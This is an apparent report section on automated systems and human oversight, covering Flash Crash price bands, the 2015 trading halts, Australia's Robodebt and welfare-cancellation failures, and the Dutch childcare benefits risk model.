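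High-frequency traders got much of the blame. An earlier presentation of the same research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's volatility. The researchers concluded that these traders had not caused the crash, because they traded E-minis in the same way as on the three days before. But they usually bought as prices rose and sold as they fell, which does little to steady a falling market. The finding covers only futures. In the stock market, the joint report found that some high-frequency traders sold aggressively while others cut back or stopped trading.

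The fund's program was only part of the problem. Any sudden rush to sell might exhaust the buyers, so regulators needed limits that would work whatever the cause.

### From cancelled trades to price bands

As a first remedy, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, agreed after the market closed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price. Nearly two-thirds of the 5.5 million shares in those trades had sold for less than a dollar each. If an investor's stop-loss order had sold Procter & Gamble at $39.37, the sale stood, because that was only about a third below the earlier price. CME Group urged regulators to set in advance the standard for cancelling trades.

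| Response | What it does | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trades | Reverses extreme trades | Exchange officials, afterwards |
| Single-stock circuit breaker | Pauses a share after a 10% move in five minutes | Software |
| Limit up-limit down | Blocks trades outside a moving price band | Software |
| Pre-trade risk controls | Check an order before it reaches the exchange | Brokers' software |
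| Better trading records | Show who traded what and when | Investigators, afterwards |

The SEC introduced circuit breakers quickly. According to Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), it approved five-minute trading pauses for S&P 500 shares on 10 June and extended them to the larger Russell 1000 index and some funds on 10 September. Their weakness was that they responded only after the price had moved.

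Limit up-limit down, which replaced them from April 2013, prevents the extreme trade from happening at all. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges and FINRA, who run the system, explains it with a large company's share that has a reference price of $25.00. The reference price is the average over the past five minutes, and the band for such a share is 5% either way:

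- lower limit: $25.00 − (0.05 × $25.00) = $23.75
- upper limit: $25.00 + (0.05 × $25.00) = $26.25

If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price in that time, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

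The band also moves with the five-minute average, so if the average falls to $24.60, the limits become $23.37 and $25.83. A share can still lose much of its value on bad news, but only in steps. Had these limits existed on the afternoon of the crash, a reference price of $60 for Procter & Gamble would have ruled out any trade below $57.

Both the circuit breakers and the bands are clearly better than allowing sales at a cent, but it is less clear how much the bands improved on the circuit breakers. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, compared the systems in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares and more common in the rest, and the number of trades cancelled as clearly erroneous did not fall. The LULD Plan Participants later told the SEC they believed the bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves. They run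 the system, so the economists' more mixed findings deserve more weight.

Pre-trade controls deal with different problems, such as typing errors and runaway programs. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* mentions that under the SEC's Market Access Rule, brokers check orders for risk and plausible prices before sending them on. Such checks can catch those errors, but they might not have caught the 75,000 contracts, because the fund's program sent them in small orders and CME's automatic limits on order size were already working that day.

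Regulators also wanted to find out faster what had happened. In Markets Media's *The 'Flash Crash'* (2017), Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, an industry group, said regulators had made great progress with MIDAS, the SEC's system for analysing trading data. Spencer Mindlin, an analyst at Aite Group, pointed out that the newer Consolidated Audit Trail covered only US shares and options. It left out futures, where the selling on 6 May began. In March 2026 the SEC let the exchanges delete audit-trail data more than three years old to save money, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

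### Why the limits are automatic

Most of these measures kept decisions automated. Software calculates the bands and blocks the trades without human approval, although exchange officials choose the percentages in advance and traders can use a pause to read the news and change their orders.

No person could have checked each order in time. The hour of trading that CME's staff reviewed contained more than three million system messages, an average of over 800 a second. Someone could perhaps have stopped the whole market during the steepest fall, but they would have had only three and a half minutes to decide whether prices were falling because of the European debt crisis or because buyers had disappeared. Regulators published their explanation nearly five months later.

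To apply a price band, software only has to compare a price with a recent average, and an unnecessary pause usually delays traders by five minutes. No such comparison can show at once whether a welfare debt is wrong, but an official has time to check the debt before anyone has to pay, which makes human oversight more practical than it is in trading. An automatic halt for an AI system would need something as easy to measure as a price.

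Some evidence supports human judgement even in fast markets. Harts argued that shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did not crash on the exchange itself, because it halted trading and professionals decided when to reopen. Boulton and colleagues studied 29 NYSE-listed companies whose shares had trades cancelled on other exchanges. The NYSE handled 23.2% of trading in these stocks the day before the crash and 28.5% on 6 May. Traders may have gone there because its market makers had a duty to keep trading. But the researchers also mention that faster traders may have been taking advantage of NYSE quotes that were slow to update.

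### What investors said and did

In an AP-CNBC poll a few months after the crash, 61% of investors said recent volatility had made them less confident about buying and selling individual shares, according to CBS News' *CNBC Poll*. Financial Planning's *61% of Investors Wary of Individual Stocks* adds that 86% of the 1,035 respondents thought the market was unfair to small investors but favourable to banks, hedge funds and professional traders.

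The question was about volatility in general, so the 61% includes people who were worried about Europe or still shaken by the 2008 financial crisis. Crossing Wall Street's *Poll Shows Investors Distrust* reports that more than half of investors with at least $250,000 blamed computerised trading for the big price swings, compared with about a third of those with less than $50,000. Although the seller on 6 May was a mutual fund group, 62% of respondents still considered mutual funds a good investment. Many mutual funds own shares, so respondents seem to have been warier of trading shares themselves than of owning them through a manager.

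Investors kept most of their money in equity funds after the crash. They withdrew a net $16 billion in May 2010, which the research firm Strategic Insight put at 0.3% of those funds' assets, according to PLANSPONSOR's *May Net Fund Outflow Slowed* (2010). Morningstar (2010) estimated that nearly $15 billion left funds investing in US shares, the most in any month since March 2009. But exchange-traded funds, which include many of the securities worst hit in the crash, took in $4.8 billion.

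Even the $16 billion can't all be due to the crash. The average stock fund lost 8% of its value that month, which is reason enough for some people to sell. Barr (2010), in *Stock funds shrivel for seventh straight week*, reported outflows in each of the seven weeks to 16 June, so the first of those weeks ended on 5 May, the day before the crash.

Investors had also been leaving stock funds for years. McIntyre, in *Investors Nervous About The Markets Head For The Exits*, quotes net withdrawals of $244 billion between January 2008 and July 2010, or about $8 billion a month. On that rough comparison, May's outflow was $8 billion more than usual, and falling prices and the European debt crisis contributed to that excess along with the crash. In *July 2010 Data Show Continued Trend Toward Bond Funds* (2010), Brian Reid, chief economist of the fund industry's trade body, likewise saw a broader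 change in how people divided their savings.

Professional traders became more cautious too. Boulton and colleagues compared spreads in the two weeks before the crash and the two weeks after it, for the 29 companies with cancelled trades and 29 similar companies without any. The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. A wider spread makes trading more expensive and suggests that those quoting prices see more risk.

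| Average for each group | Two weeks before | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, cancelled trades | 0.093% | 0.111% |
| Spread, no cancelled trades | 0.086% | 0.098% |
| Shares on offer at the best prices, cancelled trades | 3,314 | 2,585 |
| Shares on offer at the best prices, no cancelled trades | 2,935 | 2,206 |

Spreads widened by 0.018 percentage points in the first group and 0.012 in the second. If the second group shows what would have happened anyway, only the remaining 0.006 points, or 60 cents on a $10,000 trade, came from having trades cancelled. But the second group's shares went through the crash too, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the effect of the crash on the whole market from that of the debt crisis.

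Investors do not seem to have rejected automated trading altogether, since they continued to hold exchange-traded products, which depend on it. According to the NYSE, these products held over $2 trillion in the US by 2015, compared with $237 billion in 2004, though rising share prices account for part of that growth.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

These products were also central to the first severe test of the price bands. US markets opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015 after a sell-off in Asia. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 5.2% at the opening and 7.8% five minutes later, but had risen above its opening price by 9:40, according to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

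The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day. InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none.

Traders usually keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely without knowing what the shares are worth, and they can't do it at all while trading in the fund is halted. That morning they faced both problems. The NYSE opened stocks partly by hand, and by 9:35 only 38% of its S&P 500 companies had opened. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

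Halts could then slow the recovery in prices. The NYSE Arca exchange required a security to reopen within a set range of its last price, even if that price was badly wrong. If trading in a fund with holdings worth $50 a share halted at $35, and the range was 10%, the fund could reopen at no more than $38.50. Buyers rushing to push it back towards $50 could easily trigger another halt.

The late openings don't explain all of the volatility. A fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme price swings, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the halts to a spike in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers, much the same conditions as in 2010.

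A separate safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, would have paused trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index had fallen 7%. The index, which still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE shares that hadn't started trading, officially fell only 5.2%, while the fund tracking it fell 7.8%. As with the single vane on the 737 MAX, an automatic system relied on a reading that didn't match reality, but here the system perhaps should have acted and didn't. Human judgement about when to open shares, which Harts credited with protecting NYSE investors in 2010, partly caused the stale prices.

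The fund industry's trade body, ICI, thought the price bands had worked. In *Traders, Start Your Engines*, it blamed differences in the exchanges' rules on reopening trading and handling orders during a halt. ICI's members sell exchange-traded funds, so it had an interest in blaming the exchanges, but its criticism was specific and the exchanges could act on it. The NYSE's remedies included wider ranges for reopening prices, longer halts when buy and sell orders didn't balance, and an end to stop-loss orders on its exchange.

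### Price bands for overnight trading

The SEC made the limit up-limit down plan permanent in April 2019. In 2025, shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, but only about one in nine of these led to a trading pause. There were 10,763 pauses, an average of 43 a day and 22% more than the year before. The operating committee saw no need to change the price bands. However, most of the pauses involved smaller companies, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the bands would work in another market-wide panic.

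US exchanges are preparing to trade shares overnight, which will be a new test of the limits because there are fewer buyers and sellers at night. In August 2026 the SEC approved price bands for the hours between 9 pm and 4 am. The bands are due to start on 6 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

The overnight bands are much wider and stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale at 7:45 pm, to account for evening news. If a share closes at $25 and last sells for $24, the lower limit is 20% below $24, or $19.20, and the upper limit is 20% above $25, or $30.

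Reaching a limit at night won't trigger an automatic pause, but the share's main exchange can halt trading if it judges that the band is preventing a fair price. The share then stays halted until the overnight session ends. Exchange officials will have more discretion at night than during the day. The exchanges plan to study overnight trading before proposing permanent rules.

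## Suspending automation: Australia's Robodebt

Halting a welfare system is harder than halting trading in a share for five minutes, because people depend on welfare payments for rent and food. Australia has halted automated parts of its welfare system several times since 2019, beginning with Robodebt's automated debts.

### How averaging created false debts

Centrelink, the government's welfare payments service, calculates benefits each fortnight. People declare what they earned, and earnings above a small allowance reduce that fortnight's payment. But the tax office held income totals that often covered a whole year. Robodebt's software spread each total evenly across the fortnights and compared these averages with what people had declared.

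Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. For example, a simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

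| Each fortnight on benefits | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |

She received A$500 each time, so the software finds an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs. They also tend to claim when they are earning least, so their average for the year is usually higher than their income while claiming. The errors therefore mostly overstated what they owed.

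The comparison with tax records was still useful. Some people had declared too little income, and a large gap is a fair reason for an official to ask questions. Robodebt went wrong by treating the average as proof of a debt.

### How the burden of proof shifted

Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, and could ask an employer for payslips when the figures didn't agree. At its height the new system sent out about 20,000 letters a week. It worked roughly like this:

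1. Software found a gap between a person's tax record and the income declared to Centrelink.
2. Centrelink asked the person to confirm or correct the figures, usually online.
3. If the person didn't reply, or had no payslips to send, the software filled the gaps with averaged income.
4. The software calculated a debt, and the department began collecting it.

No official had to check the debt or contact the employer before the last step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the royal commission, which considered this removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm.

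An agency normally needs evidence to claim a debt, but Robodebt left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. Not replying counted against them, even if they had moved, were ill or hadn't understood the letter.

In 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told a Senate inquiry about several improvements, including simpler letters sent by registered mail, 28 days to reply instead of 21, and a pause in collecting debts under review (SBS News' *Senate committee investigates Centrelink debt recovery*). People now had more time to find the evidence but were still responsible for finding it. At the same inquiry, Senator Murray Watt blamed staff cuts for weakening human oversight of debt recovery (SBS News' *Centrelink urged to halt robo-debt program*).

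### Scale and legal defeat

The scheme raised more than half a million inaccurate debts, according to Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts*. The Federal Court later put the total claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of those people, or nearly A$2,000 each. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

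The department didn't appeal when the tribunal set aside averaged debts, although an appeal could have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone. Without such a ruling, each person had to contest their own debt, and most didn't know that others had won.

Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a debt, brought a test case in the Federal Court. In November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, the government conceded, and the court declared that the debt had no proper basis. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. iTnews' *Latest News* put the sum at A$721 million, a figure that later rose.

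In November 2020 the government settled a class action, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds without admitting liability. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement the next year and called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in Australian public administration. But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The scheme still looked mostly like what the trust-repair experiments would class as a failure of competence.

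### What officials knew

The royal commission's report of July 2023 made that view hard to sustain. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging in this way might not be consistent with the law. An early briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, also said the proposal needed new legislation. The version that went to cabinet a few weeks later said no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging.

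The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by never asking why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding. The commission also found that Campbell knew the proposal was likely to mislead cabinet and did nothing to correct it.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department left it as a draft, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. In September 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

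The new evidence led lawyers for the victims to appeal against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the earlier compensation. The increase only roughly reflects how much the new evidence weakened the government's case, because both sides were also weighing the cost and risk of a trial. A year later, parliament passed a bill exempting the settlement payments from certain rules, according to OPAX, a website that tracks Australian legislation (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

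Some of the changes since then directly address how cabinet was misled. Proposals to cabinet must now state whether they need new legislation to be lawful, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024). The commission had also wanted officials to attach any legal advice on that point. The government chose summaries instead, saying ministers would find them more useful. That may be true, but an official who wants a proposal to pass can soften a summary more easily than signed legal advice.

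### The pause in automated claims

In early 2023, while the royal commission was still at work, the agency that runs Centrelink, by then called Services Australia, paused automation in the processing of social security and welfare claims, according to InnovationAus' *Services Australia Quietly Paused Automation 12 Months Ago* (2024). This went well beyond stopping one unlawful method. Officials disclosed the pause at Senate estimates, hearings in which senators question agencies about their spending. The agency was reviewing its use of automation, with more attention to ethics, privacy and security.

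When the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income, it lost money that it had no right to collect. Suspending automated claims processing is different because people may have to wait for payments they are entitled to.

Waits grew, and by February 2024 Services Australia had about 1.1 million social security and health claims on hand. InnovationAus blamed the pause for the longer waits. So did opposition MP Paul Fletcher in *Adjournment Debate* (Fletcher, 2024), a speech to parliament. He said that an age pension claim took 78 days, up from 25 under the previous government, and that the pause was "surely linked" to the delays. He dated the start of the pause to March 2023 and said that some processes were still on hold.

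But his speech also contained a competing explanation. Planned staffing had fallen from 28,560 to 26,692 in a year, and the government had cancelled a contract that provided 600 call-centre workers. Briefing notes from November 2024, which Services Australia (2025) later released, attribute the pressure to a smaller budget after the pandemic and 2023 rule changes that made more people eligible for payments.

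| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Paused automation | Waits grew after March 2023 | How many claims the paused processes used to handle |
| Fewer staff | The backlog fell quickly once new staff arrived | Whether staff were making up for the missing automation |
| More claims | Eligibility widened in 2023 | How many extra claims this produced |

The best evidence on staffing is Services Australia's *CEO Opening Statement* (2024), given to a Senate committee that June. The backlog fell from a peak of 1.35 million in February to 607,000 as more than 5,000 staff started work. The wait for a low-income health care card fell from 86 days in November to 11 in May. The chief executive, David Hazlehurst, credited the improvement largely to the extra staff.

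That doesn't rule out the pause as a cause of the backlog. If software used to finish 1,000 claims a day and the agency switches it off, hiring enough people to finish 1,000 more a day will clear the queue, whatever caused it. Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own account. The agency had been asking for money to hire people, while the opposition wanted to blame the minister's decisions.

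Two details limit how much of the backlog the pause could explain. The 1.1 million included health claims, whereas the pause that InnovationAus described covered social security and welfare. Some of the claims were ordinary work in progress. According to the November briefing, the total fell by nearly a million to return to its usual level, so perhaps 400,000 claims are on hand in normal times. Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, the Senate committee's summary of the February hearing, lists call waits and staff turnover among the topics but not the automation pause.

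The pause probably made the delays worse, but these figures don't show by how much. A better test would compare claim types that lost automation in March 2023 with types that were never automated. If waits grew equally for both, staffing and demand would be the more likely causes.

The agency-wide pause was temporary and partial, not a blanket rejection of automation. Services Australia had more than 600 automated processes in operation on 30 October 2024, according to its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025). Reviewing each process first and pausing only the doubtful ones would have shortened the wait for claimants. But the agency had just spent years collecting unlawful debts, and it might reasonably have doubted its ability to tell which processes were safe.

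Centrelink has since tested machine learning on debts, in a narrower role than Robodebt had. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* reports that one pilot searched a backlog of potential debts for those likely to turn out to be no debt at all, an estimated 7% or so of the total. Staff then review the debts, so if a prediction is wrong, an official checks the wrong file first, and no bill goes out automatically to someone who owes nothing.

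The agency has also suspended debts for reasons unrelated to automation. For at least 17 years until December 2020, it split some people's earnings across more than one payment period when the law didn't allow this. The practice, called income apportionment, is separate from Robodebt's averaging. From October 2023, Services Australia paused collection of about 112,000 debts that might be affected, and it paused another 42,000 the following April. This pause was much better targeted than the one on claims, but it came almost three years after officials learned of the problem.

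### Automatic cancellations under a changed law

While Services Australia was holding back automation in one area, software it shared with another department was unlawfully cancelling payments elsewhere. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, don't apply for enough jobs or otherwise fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and Services Australia applies the penalties.

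A job seeker who misses an appointment without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the requirements are suitable, they can enter the "penalty zone". A first failure there costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the payment stops, and the person has to wait four weeks and reapply.

Until 2022 the law required officials to apply the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. In April that year parliament changed "must" to "may" so that officials could decide whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. They might decide it was not if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up the same afternoon.

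The software stayed the same. An official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and entered the answer. If the answer was no, the software cancelled the payment at once, without letting the official consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Officials didn't consider this separately either. The Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments this way by July 2024, and that both agencies had acted contrary to law.

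In each of these decisions, an official answered only one of the two questions in the law, and the software treated that answer as settling both. The process could easily have passed for one with human oversight because an official took part.

The mistake began with misunderstandings between teams. The department's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers had not designed the new wording to support automated decisions, and they assumed the policy staff understood what the wording meant. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" in April 2021, and called a meeting on the bill "critically important". The department replied that it didn't intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

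Later checks didn't catch the error. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Nobody had changed those rules to match the new law, so the software could pass every test and still cancel payments unlawfully. Services Australia checked for decisions that the law didn't support, but its staff believed that the law supported these cancellations.

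Outside lawyers working on another matter raised the problem in September 2023, two months after the Robodebt report. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether the department should have stopped in September, but thought it had enough information to act by March. Because the department continued the cancellations, job seekers bore the risk that the lawyers were right.

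After the department's head ordered a pause, another 45 people still lost payments automatically under a related rule. The department had earlier fixed two faults that kept people in the penalty zone too long, but the fixes created a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance about its decisions. Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had by then repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people affected by such faults.

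### A safeguard delayed by reform

Parliament had foreseen some of the danger, and the 2022 law also required the department's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility in online employment services. The department drafted one and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission reported, the department paused the framework to align it with the government's planned broader reform of automated decisions.

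The aim of consistency was reasonable, but in responding to one automated failure, the department left job seekers without the safeguard against another for more than three years. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued the rules and revised them later.

The framework might not have prevented the first unlawful cancellations, which began as soon as the law changed. The department also said the draft would only put existing protections into law. But the draft would have required steps to assure the quality of automated processes, and the Ombudsman thought developing these properly could have reduced the risk. The department has since accepted all seven of his recommendations, including one to issue the framework.

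It has also started bringing the penalties back. On 26 October 2026 it resumed cancelling payments for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a notice, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. By then it had corrected how the software counts the four weeks, and its notices now explain what people must do, by when, and how to ask for a review. People who lost payments under this rule between December 2020 and December 2025 may be able to claim compensation.

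The penalties behind the 964 cancellations need deeper changes. Garbutt-Young's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* quotes the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, on the need to change the software, the procedures and the training of human decision-makers. He is right to include all three, because software that allows discretion does little good if officials don't exercise it.

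These repairs resemble the work on the 737 MAX in that the operator stopped the system and looked for faults beyond those that had caused the harm. However, the department itself decides when its penalties can resume, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval.

### What the trust surveys measure

Australians' trust in government has risen since Robodebt ended, according to several surveys. The surveys measure different things, and none had a comparable round before the scheme started in 2015.

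| Survey | Result | What people were judging |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Public Service Commission | 62% trusted public services in 2025 | Federal services in general |
| The same survey, by service | Centrelink came near the bottom | Services that people had used |
| OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation | 38% in 2021, 51% in 2025 | The national government |
| ANUpoll, by the Australian National University | 27% in January 2020, 57% in April 2020 | Confidence in the federal government |

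The ANUpoll figures show how easily other events can hide a scandal's effect on public confidence. Confidence in the government doubled between January and April 2020, even though the government had lost the Amato case in November 2019 and was about to promise hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds. The January poll followed severe bushfires, which many people thought the government had handled badly. By April, the government was responding to the pandemic with large emergency payments, including higher unemployment benefits.

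The increase in trust that the OECD recorded began in 2021, after the refunds, so it can't show how far Robodebt reduced trust. Australia also changed its government in 2022. Someone who disliked the old ministers might report more trust in the national government under new ones without knowing anything about how Centrelink calculates debts.

National averages would miss much of the damage anyway. The 433,000 people who received unlawful debts were roughly 2% of Australian adults. If 60% of them had trusted public services beforehand and none did afterwards, the national figure would have fallen by only about 1.3 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the usual variation between surveys. News coverage could have reduced trust among many other people, but a national average can't separate that effect from their other reasons for losing trust.

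Centrelink's low score is more relevant but has several possible causes. The agency refuses claims and recovers overpayments, which would make it less popular than most services even if it never made a mistake. Average waits on social security phone lines peaked at about 33 minutes in February 2024. People may also remember Robodebt, or have heard about the penalties for job seekers.

To isolate Robodebt's effect on trust, researchers would need to compare people who received false debts with similar claimants who didn't, ideally with trust ratings from before the letters arrived. They could then see whether refunds or compensation restored any trust. Counting claims wouldn't be enough, because although Longoni and colleagues found some reluctance to claim in their experiments, real claimants often need the money whatever they think of Centrelink.

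### Law reform by late 2026

In 2023 the government accepted the royal commission's recommendations for a legal framework on automated decisions and a body to audit them, but a year later it still listed both as ongoing. In July 2026 it moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Carolino (2026) reports in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* that the government also included a framework for such decisions among its AI safety considerations that month.

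On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill with more detail. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) recorded it as still before parliament. According to the site's summary, federal agencies would have to:

- assess the risks before automating a significant decision
- tell the people affected and explain the decision
- make sure that a person can override high-risk systems
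- list their systems on a public register.

The bill would also prohibit most automation of discretionary judgements and let the Ombudsman review and audit systems. Existing social security law is much looser because it lets the department's head use computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the head's own. The head is therefore responsible for each decision, but the law doesn't require anyone to look at the case.

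A ban on automating discretion would cover cases like the 964 cancellations, but these were already unlawful, and the department continued them because it hadn't noticed. Audit powers might have helped more. An auditor who compared the software with the current law rather than the department's business rules could have found the missing step in 2022.

For that to work, auditors would need to examine the software and the legal advice themselves rather than rely on the departments' account, as the Ombudsman did with Robodebt in 2017.

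## Registers, audits and withdrawn algorithms: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government created a public register of algorithms and a supervisor for them, which gave outsiders more to audit. Neither existed when the tax administration was wrongly pursuing parents. Several Dutch cities have since withdrawn fraud models, including one that Amsterdam had designed to avoid another scandal.

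### From a risk score to a repayment demand

The Dutch state covers part of what working and studying parents spend on registered childcare, from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so small repayments are a normal part of the scheme.

In 2013 the tax administration began scoring applications and renewals with a risk model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what could happen next:

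1. The model estimated how likely an application was to be wrong. One of its factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score.
2. If the score was high, the tax administration stopped the family's payments. An official then reviewed the file without knowing what had raised the score.
3. The official asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.
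4. The official could label the parent a fraudster, however small the mistake. For a missing signature, the tax administration could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had paid.
5. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax administration assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. The parent then couldn't repay in instalments.

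Parents without Dutch citizenship were entitled to the benefit if they lived in the country legally. Their nationality still made an investigation more likely, which Amnesty International considers racial profiling.

The size of the debt came from the "all or nothing" reading of the law. Suppose a low-income family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 96% of that, or €11,520, and the parents pay the other €480. Later they have proof of paying only €380 of their share.

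| Reading of the law | Costs that count | Benefit due | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | €11,900 | €11,424 | €96 |
| All or nothing | €0 | €0 | €11,520 |

A high-income family with the same bill and the same missing €100 would have had to repay about €4,000. Under the strict reading, the lowest-income families therefore had to repay the most, because they had received more in benefits.

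### How much harm came from the algorithm

Most of the financial damage came from how the law was interpreted. Families chosen by lottery rather than by the model would still have faced full repayment. The family in the example would have owed €96 if officials had kept the model but applied the law proportionately, though it might still have gone without payments during the review. The harsh approach to fraud also began in 2011, two years before the model. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

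The model influenced who suffered by steering officials towards people without Dutch citizenship. Officials also stopped payments on the basis of a score, which harmed people before anyone had read their files.

Some of the damage came from how officials and software worked together. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, applied a method from safety engineering to the tax administration and found three problems:

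- Several divisions entered warnings about people in a central database, each by its own rules. Caseworkers couldn't tell who had added or changed a warning.
- The tax administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Any new warning about someone on the list went to a caseworker, and until 2019 data from the list also helped train the risk models. People stayed on it for 4.8 years on average.
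- Staff marked some files with a "1x1" box, meaning that the case needed further assessment. Debt collectors thought it meant proven fraud and refused those parents a personal payment plan.

A monitoring list can make a group look riskier by leading officials to check more of its members. Suppose 5% of parents in every group make mistakes, and officials check 100 parents from one group and 200 from another. They find 5 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on these totals will rate the second group as riskier and send officials even more of its files. Comparing the share of checked parents who made mistakes would avoid this particular error, since it is 5% in both groups.

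A clearer label and better training could have fixed only the "1x1" error. Fixing the other two required somebody to be responsible for the whole process, but no division had that responsibility.

Politicians had pushed the tax administration to treat fraud severely. In 2013, after a Bulgarian criminal group had defrauded the benefits system, both chambers of parliament unanimously passed a tougher anti-fraud law within six months. They did so even though the responsible state secretary had warned that rigid rules could hurt innocent people. The tax administration also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which rewarded officials for reclaiming money whether or not the fraud accusation was right.

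Parliament was slow to correct this. A few members kept asking questions, but ministers routinely withheld documents on the grounds that they contained officials' personal opinions on policy.

The Council of State advises on new laws and also contains the highest administrative court. While parliament was considering the benefits law, the Council warned that leaving out a hardship clause could lead to grave injustices, but parliament left it out. The Council's court overruled lower courts that preferred a milder reading of the law, until it held in October 2019 that the law did allow proportionate decisions.

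That reversal makes it hard to blame the wording of the law alone. Each earlier ruling had given the tax administration good reason to think it was acting lawfully. Robodebt's officials didn't have that excuse, because tribunal members kept ruling against them.

### Resignation and compensation

The parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. It promised recognised victims a fixed sum of €30,000, and more to those with greater losses. Amnesty International objected that this gave no effective redress for discrimination.

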